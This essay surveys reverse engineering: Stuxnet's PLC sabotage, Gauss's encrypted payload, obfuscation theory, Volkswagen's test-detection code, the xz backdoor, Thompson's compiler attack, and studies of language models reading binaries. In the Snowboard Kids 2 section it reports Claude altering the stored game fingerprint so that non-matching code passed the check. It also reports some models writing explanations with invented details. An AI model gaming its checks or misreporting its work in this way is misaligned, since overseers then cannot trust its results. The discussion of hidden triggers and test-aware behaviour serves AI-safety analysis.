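Stuxnet spread through Windows computers, but it was meant to sabotage Siemens programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. Engineers program these from a PC with software called Step 7, which communicates with the controller through a library file. Stuxnet replaced that file with its own version, which offered the same functions as the original, up to 109. It passed calls to 93 of these straight to the original file and intercepted the other 16. Analysts could see from the intercepted functions' names, such as `s7blk_read`, that Stuxnet was interfering when Step 7 read, wrote or listed the code on a controller. An engineer who asked to see infected code got a clean copy. Symantec reported on 6 August, seven weeks after the first report,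 that Stuxnet could plant code on a controller and hide it.

Working out the purpose of the planted code took longer. One of Stuxnet's two attacks was aimed at controllers in Siemens's 315 series. Before planting anything, Stuxnet looked for at least 33 devices with the hexadecimal identification numbers 7050 or 9500. Nothing in the binary explains these numbers. The organisation behind Profibus, an industrial networking standard, assigns them to manufacturers. One belonged to a frequency converter made by Fararo Paya in Tehran, and the other to converters made by Vacon in Finland. A frequency converter controls the speed of an electric motor.

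Once analysts knew what the devices were, they could follow the attack step by step. The code waits until the converters have been running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz for long enough. It keeps a counter that starts at 1,187,136, rises by at most 60 a minute and triggers the attack at 2,299,104, so the wait is at least

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes,

or just under 13 days. The code then raises the frequency to 1,410 Hz for a short time. After about 27 more days, it drops the frequency to 2 Hz and then sets it to 1,064 Hz. During the sabotage, Stuxnet plays back earlier readings, so the operators' screens show the equipment running normally.

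None of this shows what the motors were driving. Frequency converters are also common in water systems and gas pipelines, and in February 2011 Symantec's summary still gave a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of the target. Langner had announced on 16 September 2010 that Stuxnet was aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. He first theorised that it targeted the Bushehr nuclear power plant, though the security writer Bruce Schneier noted at the time that Langner called this "highly speculative". Langner was right about the country and the programme, but the target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

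Stuxnet's other attack, on controllers in the 417 series, contained better evidence. Its code was written for six groups of 164 devices, each divided into 15 clusters of 2 to 24, and would sabotage 110 devices in each group. Symantec described this structure on 11 February 2011 and suggested that the devices could be centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Langner (2011) complained that Symantec was confirming his findings without credit, since he had published details of the data structures on 30 January. Both teams had access to the same numbers, but Langner also knew how Iran grouped its IR-1 centrifuges into cascades and matched the numbers to that arrangement. He said Symantec had missed the match.

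### What the Stuxnet code left open

Symantec and Langner disagreed about whether the 417 attack had ever worked. Symantec considered it disabled or unfinished. One function was missing from the file, and calling it caused an error. As a result, Stuxnet never created the data block DB8061, which the attack needed, and never started the attack code on the controller. Symantec also found test code and unfinished cases.

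Langner thought deliberate disabling implausible. He suggested that DB8061 might have belonged to the plant's own software, in which case Stuxnet didn't need to supply it. He estimated the program at about 12,000 lines and considered a few mistakes normal in a program that size written under time pressure. He attributed the unused code to ready-made tools. His team had also shown in the lab that Stuxnet checked controllers for a related block, DB8063, which would make little sense if nobody had ever loaded the 417 code onto a controller.

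Langner wrote that his team didn't know whether the attack had run at Natanz, but that they could definitely say what Stuxnet was intended to do. That seems the right distinction, because analysts could inspect the code, but neither team could examine the plant's system to check whether DB8061 was part of its software.

Analysts needed new evidence to answer some of the remaining questions. Symantec later obtained an older version of the worm, which contained an attack that closed valves at Natanz and would have seriously damaged the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates this version to November 2007 at the latest. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a fuller account of the two attacks, combined the reverse engineering with intelligence about the plant's design and background on uranium enrichment. His team's analysis took three years, whereas Symantec had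 guessed that five to ten core developers might have needed six months to create Stuxnet.

### What the method depends on

Analysts understand a program fastest when it resembles something they already know. In October 2011, a university laboratory in Budapest called CrySyS alerted Symantec to new malware named Duqu. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere (2012), in *W32.Duqu*, found it nearly identical to Stuxnet, except that its purpose was espionage, and inferred that its creators had either written Stuxnet or had access to its source code. But analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky couldn't tell which programming language one part of Duqu was written in, and in March 2012 they asked the public for help. It turned out to be C, one of the most familiar languages in the world, which they hadn't recognized because it was written in an unusual home-made style.

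Documented interfaces matter as much as familiar habits. The email filter can't send a message without calling the operating system, and Stuxnet couldn't change a motor's speed without using commands that the converter accepted. An analyst can look up these calls and commands even without understanding the rest of the program. Yona's hardest example was a file extracted from a router, where the analyst may not know the operating system, the programming language or even the type of processor. The analyst then has to look for patterns that match what any processor must do, such as repeat instructions and move data in memory.

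An analyst who can run a program repeatedly can replace long chains of reasoning with experiments. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study, who was examining software from a cheap camera, had to rely on the disassembler because setting up a simulated camera would have taken a while. The Stuxnet analysts could test the worm on Siemens controllers in their own labs, but not on the plant at Natanz.

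The successes also involved limited questions. Nanda had thought that reverse engineers try to turn the whole binary back into source code, and was surprised to learn that they rarely try to. The cases in these studies are therefore mostly evidence about answering specific questions, and offer little evidence about claims that something is absent from a program.

One participant in the 2018–19 interviews showed that a program could never read a certain piece of memory before writing to it. He traced the four possible paths through the function that should have done the writing. Two of them wrote to the memory, and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit before the read. He could rule out the bug for every input because he had only four paths to check. A function with 20 independent two-way choices in a row has 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million.

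## What happens when the author does not want the program to be read?

Developers who don't want a program to be read can obfuscate it, which means changing the code so that it is harder to read but behaves the same. Compilers also make programs hard to read, but only as a side effect. Malware authors obfuscate their code to slow down antivirus companies, and software companies do it to protect licence checks and trade secrets. The processor still has to run the obfuscated program, so everything the processor needs must be in the file or reach it from somewhere else.

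### Hiding code that still has to run

A packed program consists of a compressed or encrypted copy of the original and a short routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts. If the maker of the email filter packed it, the word "lottery" would no longer appear in the file, and a disassembler would show little except the unpacking routine. Packing usually delays an analyst only briefly, because the program unpacks itself. She runs it on an isolated machine, waits until the original code is in memory, and copies it out. This takes longer if the program restores only one piece at a time, or stays packed when it detects a debugger.

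Obfuscators can also scramble a program's control flow. The graph of `is_junk` had seven blocks, and the links between them revealed a loop over the address book. Control-flow flattening removes those links. Each block now ends by storing a number and jumping to a shared dispatcher, which uses the number to choose the next block. On the graph, any block seems able to follow any other, so a decompiler can't find the loop. Obfuscators often add conditions that always have the same result but don't look like it, such as whether x(x + 1) is even. They also replace simple arithmetic with longer equivalents, such as

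x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 · (x AND y).

To recover the original links, the analyst has to work out which numbers each block can store. Tools can do much of this when the numbers are constants, but it is harder when the program calculates them.

Virtualization, which translates code into a private instruction set, takes more work to undo. The obfuscator defines an instruction set for an imaginary processor, translates `is_junk` into it, and stores the result as data. It then adds an interpreter, a routine that carries out those instructions one by one. A disassembler shows only the interpreter, which could look the same whatever the hidden function does. The analyst has to work out what each invented instruction does and write her own disassembler for them before she can start on the junk rule. If the obfuscator creates new instructions for every program, she has to repeat most of that work each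 time. Interpreted code runs many times slower, so companies tend to protect only a few sensitive functions this way.

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) gives prices for undoing some of these methods. In April 2026, the security company's researchers took a small password checker and obfuscated it in different ways with an academic tool called Tigress. The checker scrambles the user's input in four rounds and compares the result with eight stored bytes. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, had to recover the password with IDA Pro, using only static analysis. Another copy of the model supervised the attempts and stopped any that seemed stuck.

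Two of the 22 variants hung and didn't count. Claude solved 8 of the other 20, including the one with no obfuscation. It solved four of six variants with a single transformation, three of six with two, and none of the seven with the heaviest layering. Some of the results were:

| Variant | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obfuscation | Solved | $0.43 | 2 min |
| Flattened control flow | Solved | $1.27 | 7 min |
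| Private instruction set | Solved | $6.00 | 25 min |
| Private instruction set and rewritten arithmetic | Solved | $3.85 | 19 min |
| Machine code generated only at run time | Failed | $5.90 | 32 min |
| One private instruction set inside another | Failed | about $6 or more | stopped |

Elastic gives average costs of $2.39 for a success and $4.83 for a failure, although the successes in its own table average about $2.03. The table has only one result per variant, and the private instruction set cost less to solve with rewritten arithmetic added, so chance probably had a large effect on individual costs. The failures also depend on when the supervisor gave up. Elastic compares the nested instruction sets to a Game Boy game in an emulator that itself runs in a PlayStation emulator. Claude used most of its budget recovering the outer layer, and Elastic thinks more money and a little guidance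 might have been enough.

The difference between 43 cents and six dollars hardly matters for a single important program. It matters much more to a company automatically processing large numbers of suspicious files, the situation Elastic had in mind. The benchmark also left out dynamic analysis, which a human analyst would normally use on a program like this.

### A key that isn't in the file

The methods above leave everything the program needs in the file, so a patient analyst can in principle undo them. An author can prevent this by encrypting the code and leaving out the key.

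Kaspersky Lab recorded more than 2,500 infections with malware called Gauss from late May 2012, most of them in the Middle East. Gauss stole information and carried an encrypted payload that analysts couldn't open. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how Gauss looked for the decryption key on each computer it infected.

Gauss first lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs. It adds any names in the Program Files folder that begin with a character beyond "z" in the Unicode table, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the sign "~". It joins the entries in every possible pair and adds a fixed 16-byte value to each pair. It computes the MD5 fingerprint of the result, then repeats the calculation on its own output another 10,000 times. If the final value matches one stored in the file, Gauss has found its target. It then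 repeats the whole process for the same pair with a different fixed value to get the decryption key.

Kaspersky's analysts understood this procedure completely but did not know what the payload did. They tried millions of combinations of known names without success, then published samples of the encrypted data and asked the public for help. They noted that the payload was big enough to contain code for a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment.

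*On Gauss* (2012), a blog post about the puzzle, predicted that someone would find the pair through a large search on specialised hardware, or by luck. A reader commented that the 10,000 steps took about 5 milliseconds on his PC. At that rate, testing a million candidates for each half of the pair, or 10¹² pairs, would take his PC about 160 years. Graphics processors could cut that time greatly, but the search would still fail if the right name weren't among the candidates. There seems to be no public report of anyone opening the payload since, although someone might have done so without saying so publicly.

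Gauss is therefore a real case of software that experts couldn't read even though they had every byte of it. But the encryption that stopped them also made the payload useless on every computer except the target. Gauss would have had to decrypt the code there before running it, so that computer's owner could have copied it from memory, as with a packed program.

### Can a program that anyone can run be unreadable?

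Belrose has remarked that black-box obfuscation is "provably impossible", referring to a 2001 theorem. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the full proof. The theorem does not imply that analysts can always read an obfuscated program with enough effort.

They considered an obfuscator O that turns any program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function. O(P) is a "virtual black box" if having its code is no more useful than being able to run P. More exactly, for every efficient algorithm A that reads the obfuscated code, there must be an efficient algorithm S that does almost as well without it:

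|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| is negligible.

Here Sᴾ means that S can run P on any input but can't see P's code. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can ensure, for every program, that the obfuscated code reveals only what S could compute this way.

The proof's central idea uses two programs and two long random strings, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the answer is β. Anyone who has the code of both, however obfuscated, can feed C to D and get a 1. Someone who can only run them has no code to feed to D. To her, C looks like a program that always outputs 0, because with a 128-bit α each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of producing any other output. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs doesn't. The rest of the proof combines C and D into a single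 program, with extra cryptography to handle programs too large for D to take as input.

The final result is stronger than this sketch. Barak and colleagues assumed, as nearly all cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, they constructed a family of programs whose original source code anyone can efficiently recover from the code of any version that computes the same function, but someone who can only run a random member of the family can't efficiently learn even one particular bit of its source code.

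It doesn't follow that anyone can read a given obfuscated program. The theorem means that every obfuscator fails on some program, and the programs in the proof exist only for that purpose. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and point out that programs might still be unintelligible in some other precise sense. An ordinary password check already comes close to being a black box. It stores a fingerprint of the password and compares it with the fingerprint of whatever the user types, so someone who reads the code can hardly do better than guess passwords. (The first check in Gauss works in the same way.)

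Later research has mostly concerned a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same length compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This doesn't guarantee that anything stays secret. An obfuscator with unlimited time could meet the definition by always printing the shortest equivalent program, which might be readable. But cryptographers have shown that an efficient obfuscator of this type is also the best possible one, meaning that its output reveals no more than any other equivalent program of similar length. Cryptographers proposed the first candidate in 2013. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, who had helped prove the 2001 theorem, gave a construction that is secure if several well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

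Such an obfuscator could hide a trigger from someone who can see all the code. Suppose the email filter has an extra rule that forwards the whole mailbox to a stranger if a message contains a code s for which G(s) = y. Here y is a fixed string in the program, and G is a public function that turns a random k-bit code into a 2k-bit string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one.

If the author picks y at random, almost certainly no code produces it, because codes can produce at most 2ᵏ of the 2²ᵏ possible strings. The rule can then never fire, so the filter computes the same function as one without the rule. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell the two apart, provided the author has padded them to the same length. If the author instead picks a secret code s and sets y to G(s), the rule works, but nobody can efficiently distinguish this y from a random one. So nobody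 can efficiently tell the obfuscated filter with the working rule from the obfuscated filter without the rule.

Belrose's remark is correct for the strongest definition of obfuscation, but it doesn't show that we can analyse any program. If Jain, Lin and Sahai's assumptions hold, an author can make it impossible for any efficient method to check a claim that something is absent from a program, even for a reader with full access. This favours Byrnes, but these obfuscators are far too slow for real software, and the argument concerns an author who sets out to hide something. It gives no reason to think that training a neural network would produce the same effect by accident.

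### Volkswagen's acoustic condition

Volkswagen concealed its test-detecting code from people who ran the cars but never read their software. In an official emissions test, the car drives on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. One American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Manufacturers can therefore write engine software that recognises the schedule. In ordinary driving, some Volkswagen cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. By the time the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, Volkswagen had used the code in a dozen models over at least six years.

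In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) reverse engineered the software of the engine's control unit, which Bosch makes. They were lucky to have Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts who modify their engines trade on internet forums. The documents name the variables and show the logic as diagrams. They confirmed that the main parts of the documents matched the code in the binaries. The documents called the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition", and the customer was Volkswagen.

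The detector switches on when the engine starts, if the temperatures and air pressure are within certain ranges. It then compares the distance d that the car has driven by time t with several pairs of curves. Each pair describes the limits for one possible test,

lower(t) ≤ d ≤ upper(t),

and the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive as soon as the car goes outside them. Once it has ruled out every test, it changes to its settings for normal driving. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. Californian regulators had already begun to investigate by then.

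The team wrote a program called CurveDiff to find the same logic in binaries without documentation. It searches for two calls to a standard curve function, with the same time but different curves, whose results are used in the same range check. It then extracts the curves and compares them with official tests. The team ran CurveDiff on 963 software images and got results for 924, typically in less than two minutes each. It found the detector in 406 of those 924 (44 percent), 333 of which had at least one active pair of curves.

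With access to the code, analysts could do in minutes what years of exhaust tests had failed to do, which supports Belrose's view that access is valuable. The cheating software also resembles the AI model Marks worries about, which behaves well only while someone is testing it. But CurveDiff checked for a known mechanism, and the 518 images with no match could still cheat in another way. The team found an example by hand in the Fiat 500X, whose maker had denied that its diesel cars could detect laboratory tests. One set of controls for cleaning the car's nitrogen oxide trap stops working 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, about as long as a standard test. CurveDiff would have missed this because it uses a timer rather than curves. Domke, a member of the team, was still describing such code for the courts ten years after the scandal broke. In a 2025 conference talk, he and Burger discussed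 dozens of engine programs he had reverse engineered and the difficulty of documenting them in expert reports.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024, somebody hid a backdoor from people who had both the source code and the binary of XZ Utils, a compression package used throughout Linux. On 29 March, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the package's two latest releases contained malicious code. He had noticed that logins over SSH, the usual way to control a Linux machine remotely, were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

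Reading the package's C code wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. Most of it was in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. The line that started extracting it appeared only in the release archives that Linux distributors download. The build script added the backdoor only when building a Debian or RPM package for 64-bit x86 Linux. Once installed, it stayed inactive unless the SSH server had loaded it and certain debugging settings were absent.

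The backdoor also defeated the text search that most analysts begin with. It needed to find the login function `RSA_public_decrypt`, but LWN, a Linux news site, reported that the text it searched for never appeared in the binary. The attacker had stored such names in a tree of letters instead. According to *The xz attack shell script*, the backdoor ran so early in the server's startup that it could still replace that function's address with the address of its own code. To find the address, it had to search tables of function names in memory. This slow step led Freund to investigate, so a faster backdoor might have lasted much longer.

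Once people had the binary and knew it was malicious, they made quick progress. The next day, Patrakov (2024) told the same mailing list that, according to preliminary findings, the backdoor checked a signature and then ran whatever command came with it. He stressed that it didn't bypass the login check. A longer analysis, Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, found that it could also bypass that check and let the attacker log in with any password.

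The public key for checking the signature was in the code, but no disassembler would have shown it. An x86 instruction such as `mov rdi, rbx` can be encoded as either 48 89 df or 48 8b fb, which do the same thing and look identical in assembly. The backdoor scanned 456 of its own instructions and took one bit of the key from each, according to its encoding. Securelist still reconstructed the whole procedure.

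Analysts could therefore explain how the trigger worked, but only the holder of the private key could use it. Each signature also covered the identity of one server, so nobody could record a command and send it to another server. A tester without the key would have seen a normal server no matter how many logins she tried. The trigger resembles the one in the obfuscated email filter, except that the xz attacker could not hide the check itself, so analysts could find it by reading the binary.

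### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code. Any reader of a login program's source code might notice an ordinary backdoor in it. An attacker can hide the backdoor by removing it from that source code and changing the compiler so that it adds the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. At this stage, a reader of the compiler's source code could still find the change.

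The attacker therefore makes one more change, so that when the compiler detects that it is compiling a compiler, it inserts both changes into the new one. The attacker can then delete both changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who compiles that clean source with the infected binary gets another infected compiler, which still adds the backdoor to the login program.

The malicious instructions are still in the binary. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a skilled reverse engineer could find and remove them, though an infected compiler might also tamper with her disassembler. This is a rare case where the machine code is a better guide to a program's behaviour than the source code, even with its names and comments.

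The computer scientist David A. Wheeler found a way to check a compiler without reading its machine code, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that A is the suspect compiler's binary, s is its source code, and A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles s. The owner takes an unrelated compiler T and does two compilations:

X = T(s), then Y = X(s).

X's machine code differs from A's because T produced X. But if A does what its source code s specifies, as X does, both should produce the same output when they compile s, so Y should match A byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, Y will lack the backdoor and differ from A.

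Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including an old version of GCC, the main compiler for Linux. The trusted compiler, T, can have bugs or even a backdoor of its own, as long as it doesn't tamper with this compilation in the same way as the compiler being tested. A mismatch between the resulting binaries may have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the file. A match only shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code to find out whether it is safe.

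## How large a program can be read, and have language models changed the answer?

Analysts who answer specific questions leave most of a program unread, so their work is weak evidence of how large a program people could read in full. Fans of old video games provide better evidence, because several groups of volunteers have tried to reconstruct a game's complete source code from its binary.

### Rebuilding a game byte for byte

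The volunteers use the byte-for-byte test described earlier and call the method matching decompilation. A volunteer takes the assembly of one function, writes C code that seems to do the same thing, and compiles it with the compiler the game's developers used. If the bytes differ, the volunteer rewrites the code, perhaps by swapping two lines or adding a variable. Once every function matches, compiling the whole project reproduces the original game code.

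Fans finished decompiling Super Mario 64 in 2019 after about two years, according to *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled*, a report by the games news site VGC. According to the same report, a group called ZRET finished The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time in 2021, which took nearly two years and, by the group's account, "dozens of people". Nintendo Life (2024) reported that the same group took over three and a half years, starting in March 2021, to decompile the sequel, Majora's Mask.

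These are calendar years of spare-time work, and nobody seems to have counted the hours. Majora's Mask uses the same engine as Ocarina of Time but took longer to reverse engineer, which may reflect the number of available volunteers more than the code itself.

The games are small by today's standards. A Super Mario 64 cartridge holds 8 megabytes, much of it graphics and sound. The terabyte in Byrnes's thought experiment is 125,000 times as large. The volunteers also had advantages that a malware analyst lacks. They knew which compiler to use, and the developers hadn't obfuscated the code. ZRET worked from a version of Ocarina of Time that still contained the developers' debugging commands.

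A complete match doesn't mean anyone understands the whole game. After ZRET matched its last function, it still had to rename, reorganise and document the code. The Super Mario 64 volunteers also still had naming and documentation to do after decompiling all of the code.

### Half a million files a day

Antivirus companies can't spend years on each program. Kaspersky reported that its systems detected an average of about 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025. If an analyst spent one hour on each file, the company would need 62,500 analysts working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

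Software therefore does most of the sorting. A system can compare a new file's fingerprint with those of known malware, but changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, and packing changes nearly the whole file. So companies also compare features that are more likely to survive such changes, such as the list of imported functions or the order of the instructions. One way to compare two functions a and b is to count the instructions that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If that number is d(a, b), a simple similarity score is

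1 − d(a, b) / max(length of a, length of b),

which is 1 for identical sequences and 0 for sequences with nothing in common.

Companies also run files on isolated machines and record which other files they change and which servers they contact. If a new file looks or behaves like a known family of malware, it gets that family's label. Trained classifiers score many of the others. Analysts study only a few files closely, typically because the files are unusual or an important customer has been attacked.

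This works because most new malicious files are variants of older ones. It only checks whether a file resembles something already known to be bad, which it can do for a huge number of files. Nobody comes to understand half a million programs a day this way. A truly new program that does nothing suspicious during its test run may get through.

### Does a language model help a human analyst?

Analysts began using language models to read programs a few years ago. Basque, Doria and colleagues measured the effect in *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026) by observing 48 people for 109 hours. Half described themselves as experts and half as novices. Each person worked on two programs written for the study, each with 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of source code.

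For each program, participants had to explain how an outsider could read a protected file. One program, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. Its `show` command fails to check file paths properly, so anyone who types `show ../admin/.shadow` sees a fingerprint of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker has only 65,536 possibilities to try. The other program, RPC, is a server with its own encrypted protocol and passwords that can be predicted from the time.

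Participants used IDA Pro and could not run the programs. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they could also ask a language model (GPT-4o or another of its generation) to summarise a function, suggest names, recognise a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. Two researchers scored each participant's written explanation out of 8, and the team divided the score by the minutes taken.

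With a model's help, novices earned about 98 percent more points per minute, and their rate was no longer statistically distinguishable from the experts'. Experts hardly improved. The size of the novices' gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives their average rate without help as 0.04 points per minute in one place and 0.06 in another. Their rate with help was 0.07, so the gain would be much smaller if the 0.06 figure is correct.

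The models were especially good at recognising standard algorithms, which participants identified up to 2.4 times faster with a model's help. One novice was surprised to see a model identify an encoding method and a cipher almost instantly. Experts may already know such algorithms by sight, which could explain why they gained less. Some experts also lost time on vulnerabilities that the model had made up.

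Participants with a model also recovered at least 66 percent more names, types and comments. But people who wrote more of these themselves tended to understand the program better, whereas those who accepted more from the model did not. This may be because naming a function requires deciding what it does. People may also write more names when they already understand the code.

### Models on their own

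In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine newer language models working without a human. Each model tried each program five times. The models could use 61 IDA Pro functions, such as decompiling a function or listing its callers, but again could not run the program. GPT-5.1 graded the explanations on seven points and agreed with human graders on 94.5 percent of a sample of 200 judgements.

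For each program, the team compared the models with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute. A test that merely fails to find a difference doesn't show that two groups are equally good, so the researchers tested whether they could rule out a gap of more than one point. The hypothesis to reject was

mean score of the model − mean score of the top ten ≤ −1.

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed this test on both programs. These are some of the average scores out of 7:

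| Person or model | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three best models took about 11 minutes per program. The top ten people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets, so the models were roughly seven times faster on RPC and four times faster on Secrets.

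These results may overstate the models' ability. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, and Doria and colleagues could not rule out that a model had seen them. The scoring rules and reference answers were never public, which reduces this concern a little. The sample was also only two programs, both tiny. On the other hand, AI companies have since released newer models, which may perform better than those in the study.

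Models scored zero in 17 runs. In about 12 of these, the model made no more than two useful requests to IDA, then produced a complete explanation with invented details. Only models with publicly available weights did this. Someone who saw the explanation but not the log of what the model had looked at could easily have believed it.

Some of the weaker models could read the code but were poor at finding it. Gemma 4 is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the researchers put all of RPC's decompiled code into the prompt, its average rose from 3.2 to 6.8 with IDA's output and to 7.0 with Ghidra's. This suggests that searching a binary with tools is a separate skill that becomes more important as programs grow.

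The best models also searched very differently from people. On RPC, 82 percent of the moves in a typical strong run went to a function that neither called the current one nor was called by it, compared with 7 percent for the top human participants. People were returning to a function they had already seen in 86 percent of their views, compared with 8 percent for the models. Both groups eventually viewed over 90 percent of the program. In what Doria and colleagues call "greedy fetching," a model collects nearly all the code and relies on having it in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

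A model can do that with 26 functions, but the experts in earlier sections worked on programs with thousands and avoided reading most of them. To see how large a program greedy fetching could handle, the researchers decompiled 4,000 real binaries, 1,000 in each of four groups. They counted how many produced code too long for a context window of one million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The code was too long for 1.9 percent of the programs that come with Linux and 39.1 percent of popular Windows applications. Assembly took up about twice as much space as decompiled code.

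Most binaries therefore fit in the context window, but the researchers left out packed files and several common application frameworks. They also counted each file separately, although a large application often consists of many. The experiment measured only length, so it doesn't show whether a model would understand a program that fits. On the two small test programs, the strongest models never filled more than about 6 percent of their windows, so their high scores don't show how well they would read a program that filled most of the window.

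### An agent works through a Nintendo 64 game

For larger programs, some of the best evidence comes from hobbyists. In September 2024, Chris Lewis began decompiling Snowboard Kids 2, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game with a few thousand functions. In late 2025 he wrote a script that gave Claude one function at a time, starting with those that looked easiest, and let it work unattended for hours. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis reported more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could eventually match about 79 percent of the functions.

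The matched share of the game's code rose quickly from about 25 percent to 58 percent, and then progress slowed. Lewis explained in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that he sped it up again by showing Claude matched functions that resembled the one it was working on. Human analysts use familiar patterns in a similar way. One of his tools for finding such functions counts differences between instruction sequences, much like the malware systems above. Showing Claude these examples raised the matched share to around 75 percent. In early January 157 functions were left, and further work reduced that to 124.

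Most of the remaining functions were long, drew graphics or did mathematics. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions of more than 1,000 instructions. But neither Lewis nor Claude had managed to match one function of just 86 instructions after months of trying, even though Lewis knew that it computed an inverse square root. He thought the project might have stalled for good.

A little under two years after he started, Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function matched. OpenAI's Codex 5.5 was the most effective model on the last ten functions, which were among the hardest, but other volunteers also worked on those ten, and Lewis considered their help more important than any model's. Some functions match only because he inserted assembly instructions to make the compiler produce the required output.

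*Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, published in the programming newsletter *GambiConf*, describes a more controlled test on 60 functions from two unfinished projects, Sonic Advance 3 for the Game Boy Advance and Animal Forest for the Nintendo 64. The sample had equal numbers of functions rated easy, medium and hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked alongside conventional tools, had up to 12 attempts at each function, and went through each game's functions three times. On average, the system matched 74 percent of the functions. Twelve functions failed every time, and only seven had different outcomes in different runs, so repeating the same procedure wouldn't have helped much.

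In a follow-up test, GambiConf's *Fable 5* reported that a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, matched five of the twelve functions that had always failed. Neither model matched the other seven, about 12 percent of the 60 functions. Fable 5 cost 3.5 to 4.6 times as much as Sonnet on comparable functions, and all its successes came within three attempts.

Matching suits language models unusually well because a program can check every attempt. If the bytes match, the work is right, however strange the model's reasoning was. But the check needs protection. When Claude couldn't match one function, it changed the stored fingerprint of the original game that Lewis's script used for comparison. The script then accepted the wrong code, and Lewis had to undo all the work that followed. He later blocked changes to the fingerprint.

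No such check exists for whether someone understands the game. Lewis wrote that many of his matched functions still had generated names, and had earlier remarked that ugly code with the right bytes is hardly more useful than assembly. Later, while tidying and documenting the code, he found a cheat code that had been in the game since 1999 without anyone knowing about it. Matching alone wouldn't have revealed it, because a function can match before anyone knows what it is for.

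### Malware and closed-source products

Microsoft tested an AI system on real malware in Project Ire, which it announced in August 2025. The system uses decompilers and other tools to study a file without any information about its origin. It records the evidence for each conclusion, then decides whether the file is malicious.

Microsoft reported Project Ire's precision, which is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and its recall, which is the share of malicious files that it flagged. On a public collection of Windows drivers, which are programs that let the operating system control hardware, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems hadn't been able to classify, precision was 0.89 and recall was only 0.26.

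The difficult files are the more informative test, since they would otherwise have gone to human experts. When Project Ire flagged one of them, it was usually right, but it missed about three out of four malicious files. Microsoft also said that Project Ire wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the harmless ones. These rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious, as were roughly half of those Project Ire didn't flag, so the lack of a flag was almost no evidence that a file was harmless.

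In April 2026, Anthropic made much larger claims for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model could reconstruct plausible source code from a stripped binary. Anthropic then gave the model both the reconstructed source and the binary, and asked it to look for vulnerabilities and check its findings against the binary where appropriate. The check matters because language models can silently fix a bug while decompiling it. Anthropic ran the procedure several times on each program.

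Anthropic reported vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some would let an attacker crash servers remotely, take full control of smartphones through flaws in their built-in software, or gain extra privileges on desktop computers. These products are far larger than the test programs in the academic studies. If the report is accurate, models can already find important bugs in large binaries without human guidance at every step.

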